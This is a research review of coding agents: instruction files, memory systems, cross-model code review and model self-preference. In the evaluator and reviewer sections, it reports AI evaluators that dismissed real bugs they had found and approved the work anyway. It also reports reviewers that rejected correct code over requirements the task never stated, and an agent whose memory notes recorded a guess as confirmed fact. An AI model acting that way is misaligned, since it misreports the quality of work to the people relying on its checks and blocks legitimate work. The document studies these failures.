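Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this growth undermines written guidance, because the model has to reread the guidance on every turn and each addition dilutes its attention to the rest. A change to the agent's code takes effect regardless of the model's attention. The paper also points out that some faults, such as messages sent to the wrong place, lie in code that no written rule can fix.

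The MOSS system rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It collects conversations that went badly, and a separate coding agent finds the cause, plans a fix and writes it. The plan and the code are reviewed separately. MOSS then runs the new version on the failed tasks in isolated containers and decides whether to continue. The user must approve the new version before it goes live, and MOSS restores the old one if the new one fails its health checks.

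The evidence for MOSS comes from one run on four office tasks (two tasks, each in Chinese and English). The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, with three attempts per task, but the same tasks had prompted the code change. Only one task ended with an average above the pass mark of 0.75. Cai and colleagues didn't compare the code change with a written rule aimed at the same failures, or measure whether agents follow rules less as the number of rules grows. Part of the code change was itself written guidance, since it inserts a hint into some tool results for the model to read. The other part blocks a certain kind of combined command.

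McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the effect of length directly in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment, which it never did without the instruction.

| Length of instruction file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
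| 500 lines | 64.0% |

Longer files did no detectable harm. But within a session, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. The decline wasn't steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. If that test confirms it, the amount of work in a session may matter more than the length of the file.

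The TellOnce experiment also found no benefit from a shorter list. Agents given only the relevant rules satisfied 54.0% of the checks, about the same as those given all 29 rules. Neither experiment tested a file that a team had added to for years, so dilution could still appear in longer files.

There is better evidence that automatic checks enforce rules more reliably than text does, even when the rules are new. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converted instruction files into checks that block forbidden commands and flag code that breaks a rule. On 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, 67.0% of patches had no violations when the agent had only the text, compared with 88.3% when it also had the checks. The share of tasks solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%, while the average time per task rose from 328 to 422 seconds. The compliance figures are biased toward the checks, because the same checks gave the agent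 feedback and scored the final patches. The share of tasks solved doesn't have this bias, because it comes from the benchmark's own tests.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. When people inspected a sample of the violations that Sharma's checks flagged in existing code, about 17% were false alarms. A model may ignore a bad written rule, but an automatic check applies it every time, so an automatic version of the Microsoft rule about "not A or not B or not C" would keep rejecting correct code until someone fixed the rule.

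## Memory systems tested on real repository histories

An instruction file is loaded in full in every session, which limits how much it can hold. A memory system can store thousands of lessons because it retrieves only a few for each task, but it may miss a lesson that would have helped or return one that doesn't fit. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on the histories of real open-source projects to see how much they help and how much they harm.

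### How a lesson reaches the prompt

In most of these systems, a model reads the record of a finished attempt and writes a short lesson from it. The system then converts a description of the lesson into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a new task arrives, the system embeds it too and compares the new embedding *q* with each stored embedding *m*:

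similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The lessons with the highest similarity scores go into the prompt as ordinary text. A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but the old fix may still not suit the new task.

*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds a bank of repair experience from an agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Each entry has a "perspective", which explains how to understand the problem, and a "modification", which gives general advice on the fix, such as warning users before removing a feature. The model that writes the entries knows whether each attempt passed, and some entries refer to the project's real fix.

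For a new issue, the system finds the ten most similar past issues. A second model picks the most useful one, and another rewrites its lesson to suit the new issue. An "Instructor" agent then plans the repair and an "Assistant" agent carries it out. To prevent leaks, the system excludes experience from later issues in the same project.

With DeepSeek-V3, the agent solved 37.8% of the 500 tasks with no experience entries and 42.0% with one. That is 21 more tasks, about as large a gap as chance could produce between two single runs. Adding more entries didn't help; the score was 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. Pasting in a past issue and its correct patch instead of a lesson didn't help either, with a score of 36.0%.

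The lessons could also mislead the Instructor. In an early version, it could cite past experience in its plans, and it kept following that experience even after exploring the code had given it better information. Supplying the lesson only as background worked best.

Most agents in real use have no answer key, so *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a model judge whether each attempt succeeded. The system draws strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones, and stores each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. It adds every new lesson and removes none. On SWE-bench Verified, the method raised the share of tasks solved from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models needed fewer steps. The developers reported these figures themselves, and a replication study discussed later reran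 the method.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on web shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% and found similar results throughout, though the simulation didn't cover coding tasks. One possible reason is that the judge's label of success or failure matters less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis, while a successful one may produce a lesson that is too general.

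*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) divides the work among a generator that attempts the task, a reflector that draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator that updates a "playbook" for later attempts. The curator is instructed to return only advice that the playbook lacks and never to rewrite the whole playbook. If there is nothing new, it returns an empty list.

This protects old lessons from repeated summarizing. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. In the process, it filed a guess about a limit on its moves under "confirmed mechanics" and then treated the guess as fact. ACE's curator avoids this kind of rewriting, but it is instructed to give new, specific and concise advice without being required to test whether the advice is true.

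### How MemDev-Bench builds a history

To test memory, Chen, Liu and colleagues started with 555 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each task, they looked for earlier pull requests in the same project, following links between issues and the histories of the files that the real fix changed. To keep the test fair, they used only pull requests that were merged or closed before the one with the real fix was opened, and they excluded any that revealed the solution.

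A model labeled each earlier pull request as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the task. Three engineers checked the labels and changed about 12% of them. Three others labeled 2,270 pull requests from scratch, with close agreement. The team then turned 4,869 earlier pull requests into working tasks, each with its own tests and a rebuilt copy of the software environment from that time.

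The experiments used 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through each task's history in order while a memory system recorded what it learned. The agent then attempted the target task three times with the memory frozen and, for comparison, three times without memory.

With open web access, the agent solved 93.3% of the tasks without any memory, often because it found the published fix. Most of the web, including search engines and code-hosting sites, therefore had to be blocked before memory could be tested. With those sites blocked, the agent solved 73.2%.

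The team used three preliminary runs to divide the tasks into two groups. The hard group was the 133 tasks the agent failed at least twice. The easy group was 50 tasks sampled from the 211 it solved at least twice, included to test whether memory would make the agent fail tasks it could already solve. Each task came with three kinds of history. "Relevant" history had 3 to 10 related tasks. "Noisy" history added unrelated tasks, for a total of 7 to 21. "Repository" history combined the related tasks with other recent work on the project, for a total of 13 to 35.

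### Small gains overall

The table shows the share of hard tasks solved.

| System | What it stores | Relevant | Noisy | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| A-Mem | The agent's own notes, with links between them | 40.4% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from sessions | 40.1% | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| MemOS | Facts and decisions, with tags and source messages | 36.8% | 37.3% | 35.3% |
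| Supermemory | Session transcripts and a graph of linked facts | 40.6% | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude-Mem | Observations from tool use and session summaries | 41.6% | 40.1% | 42.6% |
| Raw history | Complete records of earlier attempts | 39.1% | 37.3% | 39.6% |

Four of the five memory systems gained at least 2.8 points with every kind of history, while MemOS gained little or nothing. The average gain on hard tasks was between 3.5 and 4.7 points. The effect is probably real, but every row is compared with the same three runs without memory, so if those runs scored low by chance, every gain would look larger than it is.

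On easy tasks, the agent scored 94.0% without memory. The memory systems averaged 94.9% with relevant history, 93.5% with noisy history and 93.3% with repository history. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives a gain of roughly 1.0 to 2.3 points across all 344 tasks.

To count regressions separately from gains, Chen, Liu and colleagues compare every run without memory with every run with it, which makes nine pairs per task. If the agent succeeds in *k* of three runs without memory and *m* of three with it, then

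rescue = (3 − k) × m / 9

harm = k × (3 − m) / 9

If an agent solves a task in one of three runs without memory and two of three with it, rescue is 4/9 and harm is 1/9. The difference, 1/3, is the gain in score. On hard tasks with relevant history, the five systems averaged 11.7% for rescue and 7.1% for harm.

Memory may not have caused this harm. An agent that solves a task half the time will show 25% harm on average even if memory does nothing. Based on the published counts of tasks that always passed or always failed without memory, two sets of runs without memory would differ by roughly 8% in each direction on the hard tasks. The measured harm is about that size, so it isn't evidence that memory broke anything. The rescue rate is clearly higher than chance would produce.

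The evidence on noisy history is also thin. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to cause more failures. Average harm on hard tasks rose from 7.1% with relevant history to 8.0% with noisy history, but it was 7.0% with repository history, which also contains unrelated work. On easy tasks, harm was 2.5% with relevant history, 3.7% with noisy history and 3.2% with repository history. With only 50 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Rescue on hard tasks was at least 11.5% with all three kinds of history, so unrelated material didn't stop agents from using what was useful.

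Memory mostly helped agents make better edits in files they could already find. On 68 hard tasks that the agent never solved in the three comparison runs, it changed 74% of the correct files without memory, and memory rarely raised that share. The agent passed 23 to 29% of the tests for the requested fix with memory, compared with 18% without it. Some of that increase would appear in any rerun, because the team chose tasks that the agent had failed.

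Agents given complete, raw records of earlier attempts took about 34% fewer steps than agents without memory, probably because the records include searches, dead ends and test results that summaries leave out. But on hard tasks, these agents read 2.5 to 5 times as many input tokens.

The team tried 29 more memory systems once each on 150 mostly hard tasks. Scores ranged from 46.0% to 52.7% and averaged about 49.5%, compared with 47.8% without memory. The scores are too close to rank the systems from single runs. A baseline that used ordinary text search in a database scored 50.0%, slightly above the average.

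### Failures that the memory helped cause

Reading the failed runs gives better evidence of harm. Without memory, the agent solved 76 tasks in all three comparison runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues examined the memory systems' failures on these tasks and found 115 in which a stored lesson had visibly shaped the faulty decision or edit. The five systems attempted each task three times with each of three kinds of history, making 3,420 attempts, so about 3.4% failed in this way. Some of those 115 attempts might have failed anyway, and the team didn't trace successes to memory by the same method.

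In these failures, agents tended to treat a past fix as the solution instead of checking whether it suited the task. The team sorted the failures into four overlapping types but published no worked examples. The examples in the table are invented, but they start from a lesson in one of the benchmark's real tasks. The lesson is that certain methods in xarray, a Python library for labeled data, should preserve metadata such as units unless the user chooses otherwise.

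| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | The lesson's assumptions don't hold | The agent preserves metadata in a function that should drop it |
| Misapplied transfer | The fix goes into the wrong component or stage | The agent edits the method, but the metadata disappeared earlier, when the file was loaded |
| Scope expansion | The fix goes further than the task requires | Asked to repair one function, the agent changes the default across the library |
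| Failure to revise | The agent keeps the edit despite contrary evidence | A test fails because of the new default, and the agent adds a workaround |

Misapplied transfer was the most common type of failure with all three kinds of history, and it often occurred after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent with relevant history, probably because a lesson from closely related work looks trustworthy even when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Failure to revise was the rarest overall and occurred most often with repository history.

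### Where memory helped more

The largest gains come from scientific code. *MUSE* (Jin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent three levels of memory. General lessons are always in the prompt, and the five past attempts at the most similar problems are added at the start. The system looks up more detailed lessons while the agent works, for example after it writes a file. A second model, called the gate, reads up to four of these detailed lessons along with the agent's work so far and passes on at most one, with a note about what to check.

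The main transfer test used GPU kernels, which are small programs that do numerical work on graphics chips. Without memory, the agent wrote correct code for 44.3% of 140 tasks. With memory from 53 attempts at a different kernel benchmark, it reached 62.1%. That is 25 more tasks, or about three standard errors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Memory from other tasks in the same benchmark raised the score to 66.4%.

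One general lesson was to convert 16-bit numbers to 32-bit before operations that need the extra precision. In one task, the agent without memory skipped this step and its code didn't compile, while the agent with memory converted the numbers correctly.

The gate seems to matter, because correctness on the other kernel benchmark fell from 79.5% to 66.4% when the system inserted the most similar lesson automatically. The gate also writes advice, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from choosing lessons well. SWE-bench Science, which involves repairing scientific software, is the benchmark closest to the MemDev-Bench tasks. MUSE solved 34 of 84 tasks on it and the agent without memory solved 25, but that difference could be due to chance.

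*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons carry over between quite different kinds of programming. For each of six benchmarks, the agent could use only memories from the other five. General insights in ReasoningBank's format raised GPT-5 mini's average from 52.3% to 56.0%, or about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all three models improved.

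The useful lessons were mostly about how to work, such as inspecting the interfaces first and validating the result. Raw records of commands and output were less reliable. They lowered GPT-5 mini's score on Terminal-Bench from 31.5% to 27.0%, while general insights raised it to 36.0%. In all these scores, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so harm that affects only some attempts can go unnoticed.

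*Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCoder, which learns from developers' past work on a project. A model converts their commits (saved code changes) into records of the problem, its root cause and the solution. The agent decides when to search these records and writes its own queries, but it can retrieve only records from before the issue it is working on. A helper agent also uses the records to write tests and a checklist for the current repair.

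On SWE-bench Verified, this memory system raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 68.4% to 77.8%, a gain of 47 tasks out of 500. Without the helper agent the score was 76.4%, so the records account for most of the gain. Even with unprocessed commits, the score rose to 73.0%.

That is strong evidence that a project's history is useful, but weaker evidence of self-improvement, because people wrote the fixes. MemCoder can also store its own solutions after a person approves them, but the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of doing so.

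### Why the results differ

On SWE-bench Verified, memories made from agents' own attempts added about 3 to 5 points in the ReasoningBank and SWE-Exp experiments, 4 points for GPT-5 mini in the transfer experiment, and an estimated 1 to 2 points in MemDev-Bench. These gains are similar, modest and quite noisy. The MUSE and MemCoder results differ from the others and need explaining.

Differences between the tasks are probably part of the reason. The kernel benchmarks don't let the agent test its own code, so a stored warning about a compiler error gives it information it couldn't otherwise get. An agent repairing a popular Python project can usually run the tests, and its model may have learned a lot about the project in training. MUSE's design can't fully explain the large gains on scientific code, because other memory systems also improved the results. On a benchmark of programs that solve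 differential equations, Jin and colleagues report that the same agent scored 44.8% without memory, 63.6% with ReasoningBank, 83.8% with ACE and 92.2% with MUSE.

The lessons also came from different evidence. MUSE's lesson writer had access to the official test results, and MemCoder's records described fixes made by people. In MemDev-Bench, the memories came from the agent's own attempts, successful or not. MemCoder could also search a project's past commits, while the MemDev-Bench systems had at most 35 earlier tasks to learn from.

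How a system selects lessons is another likely factor. MUSE's gate can reject every candidate, and SWE-Exp's second model picks one lesson out of ten. Picking by similarity alone lowered SWE-Exp's score from 42.0% to 38.2%. The MemDev-Bench systems mostly let the agent decide whether a retrieved lesson applied, and the 115 failures happened at that step.

No published experiment separates these explanations. Running MUSE's gate or MemCoder's records on the MemDev-Bench histories would be a good start.

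### A rule that was true one level earlier

A gate can compare a lesson with the current task, but the lesson may not indicate which part of it is likely to change. The ARC-AGI-3 study shows this with a set of puzzle games that have no instructions, where each new level can change the layout and the way to win. The agent keeps its memory in scripts and text notes and can check both against a complete log of past moves.

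In one game, two markers move in mirrored directions. The action that brings them together on level 4 pushes them apart on level 5, and the effect reverses again on level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 applied the level 4 rule on level 5, where it failed. The mistake could not have been found from the level 4 log, because the rule was true on that level.

One run corrected the stored value, reused it on level 6, and was wrong again. The other two rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input on each level. On level 6, they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. A repository memory could do something similar by storing "check whether this function preserves metadata" instead of "preserve metadata by default".

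The agent never made this repair in its notes. In all three runs, it recorded the current direction as a fact for each level, without noting that it needed checking every time. Wu and colleagues found that agents added corrections to their notes but never removed the claims they had corrected. In one game, the agent described the player correctly, added a "correction" that was wrong, and later restored the first description, without marking either earlier entry as withdrawn.

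Agents also sometimes make a script less flexible when they rewrite it. In another game, a smaller Qwen model wrote a level 2 script that took the step size as an input, then fixed the step size at two when it rewrote the script for level 3.

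## What a second model's review does to the code

A wrong lesson in memory can lead a capable agent to write a faulty patch, which a reviewer is supposed to catch. Many developers now use two coding agents for this reason, one to write a draft and the other to check it. But a reviewer that can edit the draft can also break working code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*.

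### Six pairings on 116 problems

In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each worked alone, reviewed their own drafts, and reviewed the other's drafts. The tasks were 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems published after the models' training data ended.

The reviewer read the problem and the draft, looked for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and returned a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. The reviewer could not run code. The benchmark's hidden tests then scored the final program.

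| Coder | Reviewer | Solved | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

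A review's net effect is the number of drafts it fixes minus the number it breaks. Codex alone solved 83 problems. Claude's review fixed 26 of Codex's failed drafts and broke 5 working ones, which raised the total to 104. Claude alone solved 106 problems, but Codex's review fixed only 3 of Claude's failed drafts and broke 13 working ones, which lowered the total to 96.

Claude's review and Codex's own review each raised the score of Codex's drafts by a statistically significant amount. Codex's review lowered the score of Claude's drafts, but that drop was barely significant (p = 0.046 after correction for the number of comparisons). Codex's drafts solved six more problems after Claude's review than after Codex's own, a difference that could well be chance.

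For someone with access to both models, Claude working alone was the best choice, at 23 cents and 86 seconds per problem. The best pairing cost 44 cents and took 112 seconds per problem, and it solved two fewer problems. If the coder has to be Codex, a review is worth considering. Each additional problem solved cost about $1.40 with Claude as the reviewer and $0.95 with Codex reviewing itself.

Some of the fixes may have had little to do with programming. In one, the tests couldn't read a program because of formatting marks around it, and Claude removed the marks. A short script could have done this without a second model. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 fixes were like this, so formatting may explain part of Codex's low score when it worked alone and part of the gain from review.

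### Why a review can help one coder and hurt another

The value of a review depends on how many drafts were wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, *f* the share of wrong drafts the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of correct drafts it breaks, then

change in share solved = f(1 − p) − b·p

When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 of 33 wrong ones (64%) and broke 6 of 83 correct ones (7%). With 71.6% of the drafts correct, that gives

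0.64 × 0.284 − 0.07 × 0.716 ≈ 0.13

or a gain of 13 percentage points. Now suppose Codex had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at exactly the same rates. Because 91.4% of those drafts were already correct, the review would have lowered the score by about one point. At these rates, a review stops being useful once roughly 90% of the drafts are correct.

The actual loss was 8.6 points, so this explains only part of it. Codex fixed just 3 of Claude's 10 wrong drafts, probably because the problems Claude fails are harder; Claude itself also fixed only 3 of the 10. Codex also broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts, compared with 7% of its own.

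One of these regressions involved finding the median of a moving window of numbers. Claude's draft kept the numbers in a sorted list and passed the tests. Codex replaced the list with a heap, and the new version failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude repairs a single detail. But they didn't measure how often this happened, and the small repair they cite as typical of Claude came from Codex reviewing its own draft.

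The instructions may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, since the reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always had to produce a final program. Xiang and colleagues propose having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything, but they haven't tested this.

### Errors that coder and reviewer share

A reviewer won't catch an error if it misunderstands the task in the same way as the coder. Suppose a coder gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and the reviewer overlooks one error in five. If the reviewer's oversights are unrelated to the coder's errors, four faulty programs get through. But if half of the coder's errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, all ten of those get through, along with two of the others. A second reviewer with the same misunderstanding might catch those two but would still miss the ten.

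Zietsman (2026) applies this reasoning to AI code review. Two reviewers are much better than one only if they miss different things. If each misses a share *m* of all errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, both miss 9% of errors when their misses are uncorrelated, 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 30% when they always miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing new.

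There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that on one leaderboard in the 2025 paper, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

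Zietsman tested the idea on code in three small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug per function. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, every time. Bugs that broke the conventions of a particular industry were harder to find. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but Claude, Codex and Amazon Q missed it in all five attempts, and Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule.

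A different model can therefore help when it has knowledge the first one lacks. But in every attempt, all four reviewers missed a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Tests written from the industry rules caught all the bugs, but they had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were.

Zietsman concludes that AI review without an executable specification is circular, since the reviewer can only check the code against itself. The results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too strong when the reviewer has a written description of the task. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts without running anything, so it didn't repeat most of its errors when it reviewed the code. SICA's reviewer, a copy of the sub-agent that wrote the code, could have been useful in the same way.

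### Whether a different model finds different errors

Song tested the same question on a larger scale. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks), then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. The reviewers included GPT-5.4 and Claude in a fresh session, and both saw only the finished document.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found by at least one |
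|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer of these documents. Of the 145 errors where both comparisons are possible, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76.

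In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3, which reduces the benefit of a second model but comes nowhere near removing it.

These numbers are rough. Claude reviewed the full set three times, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of these runs. Across the runs, mixed pairs still found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than pairs of Claude reviews did (30.0% to 42.7%). A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by shared keywords, and the error descriptions were in Korean. In the main run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Claude found.

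GPT-5.4's advantage also came from the tutorials, not the code. Song scored reviewers with F1, which rises when a reviewer finds planted errors and falls when it makes other comments. On code, Claude scored 40.7% in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same information and 37.2% when it also had the original request. Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

Claude's second review in the original conversation scored 21.7% across all documents, significantly below the 28.6% for a single review in a fresh session. Its first review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, so the fresh session by itself made little difference.

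Song's experiment can't show whether a reviewer overlooks mistakes that the coder made without noticing, because Claude planted the errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on bugs that developers had introduced by accident. In one comparison, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent merged three independent reviews into one list of findings. The reviews came either from GPT-5.6 Sol or from three different models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

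| Review | Bugs that people caught before release into the project | Bugs that people found later | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.6 Sol review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three from the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three from different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |

Three reviews were a little better than one, but mixing models brought no further benefit. This may be because the agent that merged the reviews threw out some of the unusual findings from a different model, or because strong models miss many of the same bugs.

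### Wrong patches that look right

The reviewers in these experiments mostly saw code with ordinary or planted bugs. A wrong patch that passes a project's tests is harder to catch, because the reviewer can't rely on the tests to expose it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 agent-written patches for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of every label showed that 55 were wrong.

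Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Unlike the reviewers in the LiveCodeBench experiment, these models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high) | Cost per review at high effort |
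|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.01 |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. In practice, most patches that pass the tests are correct, so such a reviewer has only a modest effect. If one patch in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, 83.3% are correct without review, compared with 90.9% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

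The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. The stricter tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the bug report requires. A model checked the 55 wrong patches and judged that the report clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 and did not require it for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of those 6 and 17 of those 32. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but accepting many of the others may have been reasonable.

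This could also explain why reviewers often approved a patch after describing its defect. In 111 of 290 mistaken acceptances, the reviewer's comments described the behavior that made the patch wrong. The reviewer may have treated that behavior as outside the scope of the report, or given it too little weight.

Anthropic describes the same habit in an engineering account of agents that build whole applications. A generator agent wrote the application, and a separate evaluator agent clicked through it in a browser to look for bugs. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and revised its instructions. After several rounds, its judgments became reasonable, though it still missed some bugs in less visible features. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical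 than to make the generator criticize its own work.

In one comparison, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The version built with an evaluator worked, but cost more than 20 times as much. That system also had a third agent that planned the work, so the improvement can't be credited to the evaluator alone. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the generator could already do reliably. The LiveCodeBench results are consistent with this, since Claude's drafts had only ten failures for a reviewer to fix.

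Knowing the official fix didn't make Opus 5.5 a better reviewer either. When Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of each bug report and asked for a fix, it often reproduced the official one from memory. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% for bugs whose fix it remembered only in part. Opus may have checked patches less closely when they resembled the fix it remembered, but the bugs it remembers could also be harder to review.

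### Rejecting correct code

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct code and creating work for the coder. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how the reviewer's instructions affect this mistake. Models read a program and a description of a function, then judged whether the program met the description without running it. Half the programs were correct reference solutions and half contained a bug. One set of instructions required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest required a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

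The table shows the results on HumanEval.

| Model | Measure | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| | Faulty programs accepted | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| | Faulty programs accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct programs rejected | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
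| | Faulty programs accepted | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Asking reviewers for more made them stricter but not more accurate. For GPT-4o, the longest instructions prevented 4 false acceptances on this benchmark but added 77 false rejections. Of all false rejections with a stated reason, 48% were based on a claim that the program's logic was wrong, usually without an example that would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

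The longest instructions asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, yet false rejections still rose. So having the reviewer first decide whether to change the draft, as Xiang and colleagues propose, may not be enough. Asking for a fix at all may make the reviewer more likely to find fault with the code.

It is safer to run tests on both the original and the corrected program before acting on the verdict, as Jin and Chen propose. The choice of tests matters. Reflexion, for example, rewrote correct programs after they failed tests it had written itself.

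All of these models are old by now. The Claude 5.5 reviewers rejected between 6% and 20% of correct patches, although they had tools and were instructed not to reject patches for style. In 18 of 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer identified a real defect that the official fix also has.

### Self-preference and docstrings

Codex broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts than of its own. The difference could be chance, but models may favor their own code. That would be a problem for any system in which a model judges its own work, including when it picks which version of an agent to keep.

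*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models prefer their own code. Each model compared its own solution to a short Python problem with another model's and chose the better one, without being told which model wrote each. To separate self-preference from good judgment, Barkhordar and Thapa gave the same pairs to the model that wrote the other solution and to a third model. If Claude's solution really is better, the other judges should choose it about as often as Claude does.

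Only one of four model pairs showed a clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek chose Claude's solution 64.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 63.4%. The gap of about 11 points was the same whether both programs passed their tests or both failed.

Much of the gap seems to come from docstrings, short descriptions at the top of a function. Claude Haiku writes one in 98% of its solutions. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It did the same 76% of the time when comparing solutions by Gemini and DeepSeek rather than its own. Claude did not prefer its own solutions over those of Gemini, which also documents its code.

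Barkhordar and Thapa then removed docstrings, comments and type hints from all the solutions and gave local variables neutral names, without changing what the programs did. After this, Claude chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 47.8% of the time, about as often as Gemini did. The total self-preference fell from 11.0 to 4.3 points, which is within the noise.

This doesn't show which features mattered most, because they were all removed at once. But Claude's preference is unlikely to come from recognizing its own code. When shown one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it, the five models tested were right between 49% and 58% of the time, after adjusting for how readily each one said yes. Most of these models were small or fast versions, and a stronger model might do better.

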